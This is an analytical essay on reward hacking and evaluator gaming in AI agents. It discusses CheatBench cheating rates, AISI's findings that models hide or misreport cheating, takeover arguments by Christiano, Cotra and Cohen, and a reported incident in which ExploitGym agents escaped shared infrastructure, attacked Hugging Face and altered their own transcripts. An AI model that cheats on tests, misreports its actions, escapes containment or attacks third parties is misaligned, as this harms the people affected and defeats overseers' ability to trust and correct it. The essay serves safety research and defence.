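Released models have been through many kinds of training, and they respond very differently to the same opportunity to cheat. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents in ten categories of work. Nearly every task combines a prompt that makes clear it expects honest work, a clue that leads towards an answer or another shortcut, and a specific action that counts as cheating. In one task, an agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the clue, but opening the file counts as cheating.

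Overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. These are the overall rates and those for four of the categories:

| Agent | Creative writing | Protein design | Drawing | Software repair | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5% | 35% | 90% | 10% | 46% |
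| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 80% | 95% | 56% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 90% | 40% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 95% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

The writing and protein tasks are especially informative because honest work has almost no chance of passing their checks. The writing checker gives a tie only to text that nearly matches another candidate's submission, and the protein checker accepts only sequences planted in a colleague's file. So differences in honest ability can't explain why some agents cheat and others don't. Copying the planted file passes and takes about the same effort for every agent. If the penalty for cheating equals the reward, then by the payoff inequality an agent does better by copying unless it thinks it will more likely than not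 be caught. Yet Opus 5.5 never cheated on the writing task, while four agents always did.

Agents can also differ in whether they find the clue, but that probably doesn't explain the whole spread. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older models that the researchers tested separately, found fewer clues than three newer ones and also cheated less often after finding one.

So the effort an exploit takes is not enough to predict whether a trained model will use it, because the model's disposition matters too. That disposition can change quickly between versions. Claude Opus 5 cheated an average of 48.8% of the time across the nine categories other than sycophancy (shifting an estimate towards the user's view), compared with about 11% for Opus 5.5. *CheatBench* doesn't identify what Anthropic changed. If the company penalised gaming in training, the drop would be consistent with Ought's argument, because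 a penalty is part of what the system is optimised for.

However, a single cheating rate doesn't describe a model's disposition well. GPT-6 Sol cheated on every writing task but never looked for the existing fix in software repair. Fable 5.1 rarely read the other candidate's story but read the hidden marking criteria in 90% of the drawing tasks. These differences suggest that models have learned what is off limits in particular kinds of work, which is closer to Turner's account of habits than to a general pursuit of reward. Part of the difference for software repair may be that honest work can succeed there, so models have less to gain from cheating.

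The software around a model can matter as much as its training. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated at an average rate of 41.6% with Meta's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. In the writing and drawing tasks, the same switch raised its rate from 0% to 100%. Developers can't assume that a model's good behaviour in one product will carry over to another.

### Following the rules or the score

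Phan and colleagues then added one of two short reminders to the prompts for four of the agents. The exploits cost no more than before, and neither reminder mentioned a penalty:

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| With a reminder to do its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| With a reminder not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

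A system that took whatever scored highest would have no reason to change its behavior after the reminder, unless it saw the reminder as a sign that someone was checking. GPT-6 Astra almost stopped cheating. It may not have considered the files off limits before the reminder, or it may put explicit instructions ahead of the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated slightly more when told to do its own work, which looks more like o3's response to being told not to copy the reference model.

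Small changes in what a task seems to ask for can have a similar effect. The original prompt for a chess evaluation said that the test measured the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do through its own play. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to playing against "other players", Astra's use of a forbidden chess engine fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Some of the cheating under the original wording may have been an attempt to make sense of an impossible request.

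Agents cheated more often in runs where they said they suspected a test (74.6%) than in other runs (62.3%), so the data don't show that agents behave well only because they suspect a test. But suspicion doesn't necessarily make cheating more likely. An agent that finds a suspiciously convenient answer file has both a reason to suspect a trap and an opportunity to cheat.

A model does not always act on its stated decision. After the checker had rejected seven of its protein designs, Claude Opus 5 searched for a colleague's designs. It reasoned that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at them, but its next action was to open the file. One case can't show why this happens.

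### When gaming spreads to other behaviour

If training teaches a model something broader than a particular exploit, it may change the model's behaviour well beyond the tasks where it learned that exploit. Højmark and colleagues examined this with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files. The researchers then gave the models the documents about style preferences, which mention neither tests nor exploits.

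For one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to game. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Learning one exploit made both models more responsive to a grader's wishes on an unrelated matter, but the effect was much larger in gpt-oss-120b, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to game more thoroughly. The comparison with Kimi is also less natural, because the documents describe OpenAI's grader and leadership.

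Gaming learned in training can spread to more serious misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to game its training tasks also misbehaved in situations unlike those tasks. Højmark and colleagues explain that such models learn to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. *CheatBench* describes a later Anthropic experiment in which training on deliberately vulnerable tasks produced agents that attacked third-party systems in simulations to earn more reward.

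One possible explanation is that rewarding a model for knowingly acting against its developers' wishes may reinforce its willingness to disregard those wishes, as well as the exploit itself. *Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent this by telling the model during training that gaming is acceptable. The model can still learn the exploit, but using it no longer goes against its developers' stated wishes. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the spread to other misconduct.

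Inoculation prompting treats a side effect of gaming and leaves the evaluator as weak as before. It may also work less well than it appears to. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Misalignment* that common remedies can hide misconduct behind triggers in the context. A model might then behave well in ordinary tests but badly when something in the prompt resembles its training. Developers who relied only on the ordinary tests would conclude that the problem had gone away.

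### Whether models admit to cheating

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests in which agents hack into simulated systems to find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about which systems the agent may attack and how. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that training methods, including alignment training, strongly affect the rate. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models with different training also supports this view.

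In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The agent wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Training probably hadn't rewarded this exact exploit, so the agent's behavior looks more like a search for anything that might work than a narrow habit. But this is the most extreme example AISI describes, so it is weak evidence of how often models search so widely.

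AISI also asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. A model may be concealing what it did or may have misunderstood the rules, and its answer alone isn't enough to tell which. Under Turner's account, the model may also have a habit that it doesn't represent as cheating.

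The reasoning a model writes while it works is not a dependable guide either. Many models in AISI's tests did not discuss the cheating action in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for that step. Others wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of runs, the model aimed its final action at the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

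Asking models to report on themselves, or reading their reasoning, will therefore miss some gaming, which lowers the catch rate *q* in the payoff inequality. AISI uses an AI monitor to review each model's actions as well as its reasoning, and people also check the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results. AISI still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds and expects these methods to become less effective as models improve.

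## Does the argument extend from tests to sensors and institutions?

The agent that set off AISI's security alert went beyond its task and tried to get into the systems of the organisation testing it. Ought's sentence about compromising sensors and corrupting institutions applies the same reasoning on a larger scale. If a system will alter a test when that is easier than doing the task, we should expect a capable enough system to take control of the instruments, people and institutions that judge it when that is easier than achieving the intended outcome.

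Most scores outside a laboratory rest on several layers of evidence. Ought's business adviser is scored on profits, but the profit figure depends on invoices, the accountants who record them, the auditors who check the accounts, and the regulators who decide what auditors must check. False information at any layer can raise the score. The outer layers are harder to compromise than an invoice, but the benefit lasts longer because a compliant auditor improves every later result instead of just one.

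Suppose honest work takes effort *c* per task, and compromising an evaluator takes effort *C* once and then works for *N* tasks. Compromise takes less effort when *C* < *Nc*. For example, a compromise that takes 10,000 hours is more work than a single 10-hour task, but less work than doing more than 1,000 such tasks honestly.

That saving matters only to a system that plans across many tasks and could carry out the plan. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) therefore considers systems that outperform the best humans at work such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and execute plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Other versions of the extension don't require all of these abilities.

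### When measurements drift from reality

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure in which no AI system has to plan a takeover. Machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and whether an argument persuaded someone is easier to measure than whether it helped them find the truth. At first, the measure and the outcome it stands for improve together, but with enough optimisation they diverge. Police forces might reduce complaints by hiding their failures and discouraging people from complaining, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

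For a while, Christiano expects people to notice problems and respond by improving the measures and making rules against particular abuses. But as the economy comes to depend on systems that nobody fully understands, improving the measures becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people have to optimise the corrections against measures too. In the second half of the essay, he describes a more sudden danger. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because seeking influence often helps a system perform well. Such systems might behave well until a crisis gives them a reason to stop.

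The slow scenario assumes very little about AI systems' goals, since each system only has to respond to its own measure. It depends mostly on premise 5, that detection and repair do not keep pace, applied to a whole society. But it doesn't assume that the systems are simple tools. According to Ben Pace's summary of the discussion that followed the essay, some readers were mistaken to picture them as "narrow" or "non-agentic".

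The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that principal-agent research does not generally predict much worse results for principals whose agents are smarter. People already hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the research offers limited guidance here, partly because its models usually assume enforceable contracts. That assumption is reasonable for a doctor, who answers to courts and a licensing board, but it would fail if the agent could influence those institutions. Hanson's objection still has force at earlier stages, when the institutions that discipline agents are intact.

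### When human feedback rewards managing impressions

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra presents a version of the argument in which a company trains a single very capable model on a wide variety of tasks, including software development and novel-writing, and rewards it according to human feedback. She assumes that companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, that this training method is enough to produce a system that could transform the world, and that developers rely on fairly simple safety measures, mostly correcting bad behaviour when they see it.

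Her argument begins with the pressure she described in her reply to Turner, which favours a model that does whatever will score best. That usually means being helpful and honest, but occasionally managing what its overseers believe. As long as people can check its work and correct it, the model looks safe. Later, many copies of it do research faster than people can follow. Taking control of the computers that record its reward, or of the people who could shut it down, might then serve it better than continuing to please its overseers.

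The argument depends most on its last step. Training can reward a model for playing down a flaw in its code, and the argument requires that habit to extend to seizing a data centre, a very different action that training never rewards. Turner's objection that reward need not become a goal applies here. Cotra replies that many motives could produce the same behaviour, but that does not show that the habit would extend so far.

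Another objection is that developers would see small acts of deception first and train them away. Cotra answers that this would probably teach the model to wait until nobody could catch it, because developers can penalise only the attempts they catch. The earlier example of two exploits, only one of which the monitor often caught, shows how training could do this. It is less clear that a model would learn to wait for an opportunity that had never occurred in training.

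### When an agent cannot tell the reward from its purpose

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine a box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent cannot tell from its experience whether it is being rewarded for the number on the box or for the number the camera sees.

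The agent can tell the hypotheses apart by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. It then receives the higher number as its reward, which supports the hypothesis about the camera. Since all reward reaches the agent through the camera, no observation can refute that hypothesis. An agent planning for the long term would then have reason to secure the camera against anyone who might remove the paper.

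The conclusion rests on several assumptions about the agent and its situation:

- It can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.
- It understands the value of experiments and acts on that understanding.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the goal its designers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
- Its range of actions is rich enough that some way to intervene probably exists.
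- It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The assumption about bias matters most. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing before it receives any reward, and this training could favour the intended goal long before the agent runs any experiment. It could also favour other goals, since the writing includes many descriptions of cheating. The assumptions about action and opponents determine whether an agent that wants to intervene can do so. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption about a rich set of actions fails for a system restricted to simple actions, but that internet access could make many complex ones available.

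In an article published by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This is a much stronger claim than that an agent would cover a camera. It holds only if the agent keeps trying to make its reward more secure and people remain a threat to it or a competitor for resources.

The paper also discusses ways to avoid the problem and concerns about them. These include myopia, which MONA also uses, and imitation learning, in which an agent copies people instead of maximising reward. Risk-averse agents avoid actions that might turn out badly, and agents trained with inverse reinforcement learning infer a goal from what people do. A quantilizer chooses at random from the better-scoring part of a set of ordinary actions, rather than taking the best. If a person would tamper with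 the camera once in a million actions, an agent choosing from the top 1% would do so at most once in 10,000. This limit depends on tampering being rare among the ordinary actions, and the overall risk grows as the agent takes more actions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the closest real case to the argument's extension to sensors and institutions. The main accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a member of Redwood Research. One of METR's investigators, Cotra, had long expected AI systems to act against their overseers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text, and a commenter on the forum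 copy of the report criticised the terms as extremely restrictive. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in environments that it meant to keep separate, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR attributes roughly 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

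The agents attacked Hugging Face, which did not score them, because they hoped it held records, such as other agents' attempts at the same evaluation, that might reveal how the scorer worked. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

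OpenAI's emphasis is different: it describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's interpretation better explains why agents joined in even when they were already confident their tasks were impossible, since they had little reason to expect a valid solution. But METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

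Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few raised ethical doubts. One refused to take part. Still, of the 533 agents METR counted as active on the message board at the time, more than 90% joined the attack.

### Why so much effort went into cheating

Low effort cannot be what made the attack attractive, because it followed days of work by hundreds of agents on ways to fool the scorer, and a far easier exploit was already available. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym that let them work out the flag for any task without using the vulnerability.

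METR believes OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that flag. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected a stricter evaluator to read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended vulnerability. Some believed that just seeing the flag had already ruined their chances. So they chose their exploit based on a mistaken belief about how easy each one would be, and spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never installed.

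The reports also give a rough idea of the chance of honest success. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that at least one model had solved. This may partly be because agents work longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

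ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended. If that share applies to all 898 tasks, about 270 to 360 are impossible, but only 198 had not been solved by any model. The estimate may be too high, or models may have solved some tasks by cheating, which a correct flag would not reveal.

For most agents on the board, then, *p_h* in the payoff inequality was close to zero, so even an exploit that would probably fail was worth trying unless it carried a further penalty. The effort required was not much of a deterrent either, because OpenAI had given some agents budgets large enough to run for days.

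At least one agent made this kind of comparison explicitly. It was more than 90% confident in the evidence for the flag it had worked out, but it also considered interfering with the grading process. It reasoned that interference would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk above 20%, so it dropped the plan. It rejected this method because it looked more likely to lose it the score, but it didn't reject gaming the scorer in general.

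Working together also reduced the effort required of each agent. If developing a method takes 7,000 hours and 700 agents can use it, each has to contribute only 10 hours. An agent might leave the work to others, but METR saw little of this. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own task to give the group information, often after concluding that they had no chance of passing anyway. A separate calculation for each agent would not have captured that behaviour.

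### How far the case supports the larger claim

The incident is strong evidence that agents will attack an outside organisation to learn about an evaluator, but much weaker evidence that they would capture an institution. The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and private data, but they did not control its staff or decisions. The attack also produced little that helped them fool the scorer. METR found that they had no general way past the scorer by July 13, the end of the period it studied.

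The agents in METR's dataset also showed little interest in deceiving people. At least 20% expressed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and METR found that about 7% had disguised some actions, apparently in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. One agent with access to someone's email considered writing to the owner of a private dataset but worried that this would be social engineering, and METR reports that ethical constraints stopped the plan. Cotra's scenario depends on a model learning to manage what people think, and METR did not find that behaviour here.

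The accounts differ on how well the tampering worked. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR says agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if the logs and the transcripts are different records, but METR's finding means a transcript that an agent helped produce can't serve as independent evidence of what the agent did.

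The setting was also very different from a customer's use of an ordinary coding agent. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. It had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. When OpenAI later repeated part of the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

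But the behaviour began before this evaluation. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both increased during training that contributed to the main model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library it could not see. It found a way to read the hidden original, copied it, and earned a reward, so training reinforced this cheating. This supports premise 2, though the review relied on models' written reasoning, where they do not always mention cheating.

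METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had presented some of the agents' behaviour too favourably. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classifications of motive.

### Raising the cost of larger targets

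OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping controls that fail independently. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting past each of five independent checks, it has only a 3% chance of getting past all five. But if there is also a 10% chance that the checks share a weakness that defeats them all, the agent's overall chance rises to about 13%, and adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring it below 10%.

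The evaluation environment had this problem. OpenAI kept the agents in separate containers and blocked direct access to the internet, but they all shared the service for installing software, which let them communicate and get out. An institution can have the same weakness if its auditors, regulators and journalists all rely on one database or use the same AI model to read it.

Human response can also stop an attack after the first defences fail, provided someone recognises what is happening. OpenAI had several chances:

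| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads staff to agents using the software service improperly. They advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator access to the service and takes it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13. |
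| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it stops the evaluation. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, which is a good reason to have defenders who don't depend on the developer. But the attack had already slowed by then, so human response shouldn't be credited with all of the decline. Many agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped running at about the same time early on July 12, and METR does not know why.

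Penalties matter more for larger targets because a successful takeover can keep producing rewards for a long time. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for each success, succeeds honestly half the time, and expects 100 more tasks. Capturing its evaluator would give it full marks on all of them. If a failed attempt forfeits only the current task's reward, an attempt raises the system's expected total reward whenever the chance of success is above about 1%. If failure also forfeits every later reward, the chance has to be above 50%.

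The larger penalty works only if people can still impose it. A system that has captured the institution that detects fraud is less likely to be punished, so checks by separate institutions are more useful than a severe penalty from one. The system also has to expect the penalty. OpenAI prevented the research model from attacking anyone else by shutting it down, but the shutdown could influence a later model only through that model's training or what that model learned about the incident.

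Even a lasting penalty would have done little to deter many of the ExploitGym agents. Each had one task, and many had concluded that theirs was impossible, so they had no later rewards to lose. Developers could change this by rewarding agents that correctly report an impossible task. A similar option, letting agents ask for human help, sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. Developers would need some way to check these reports, or agents could earn the reward by falsely claiming that a task is impossible.
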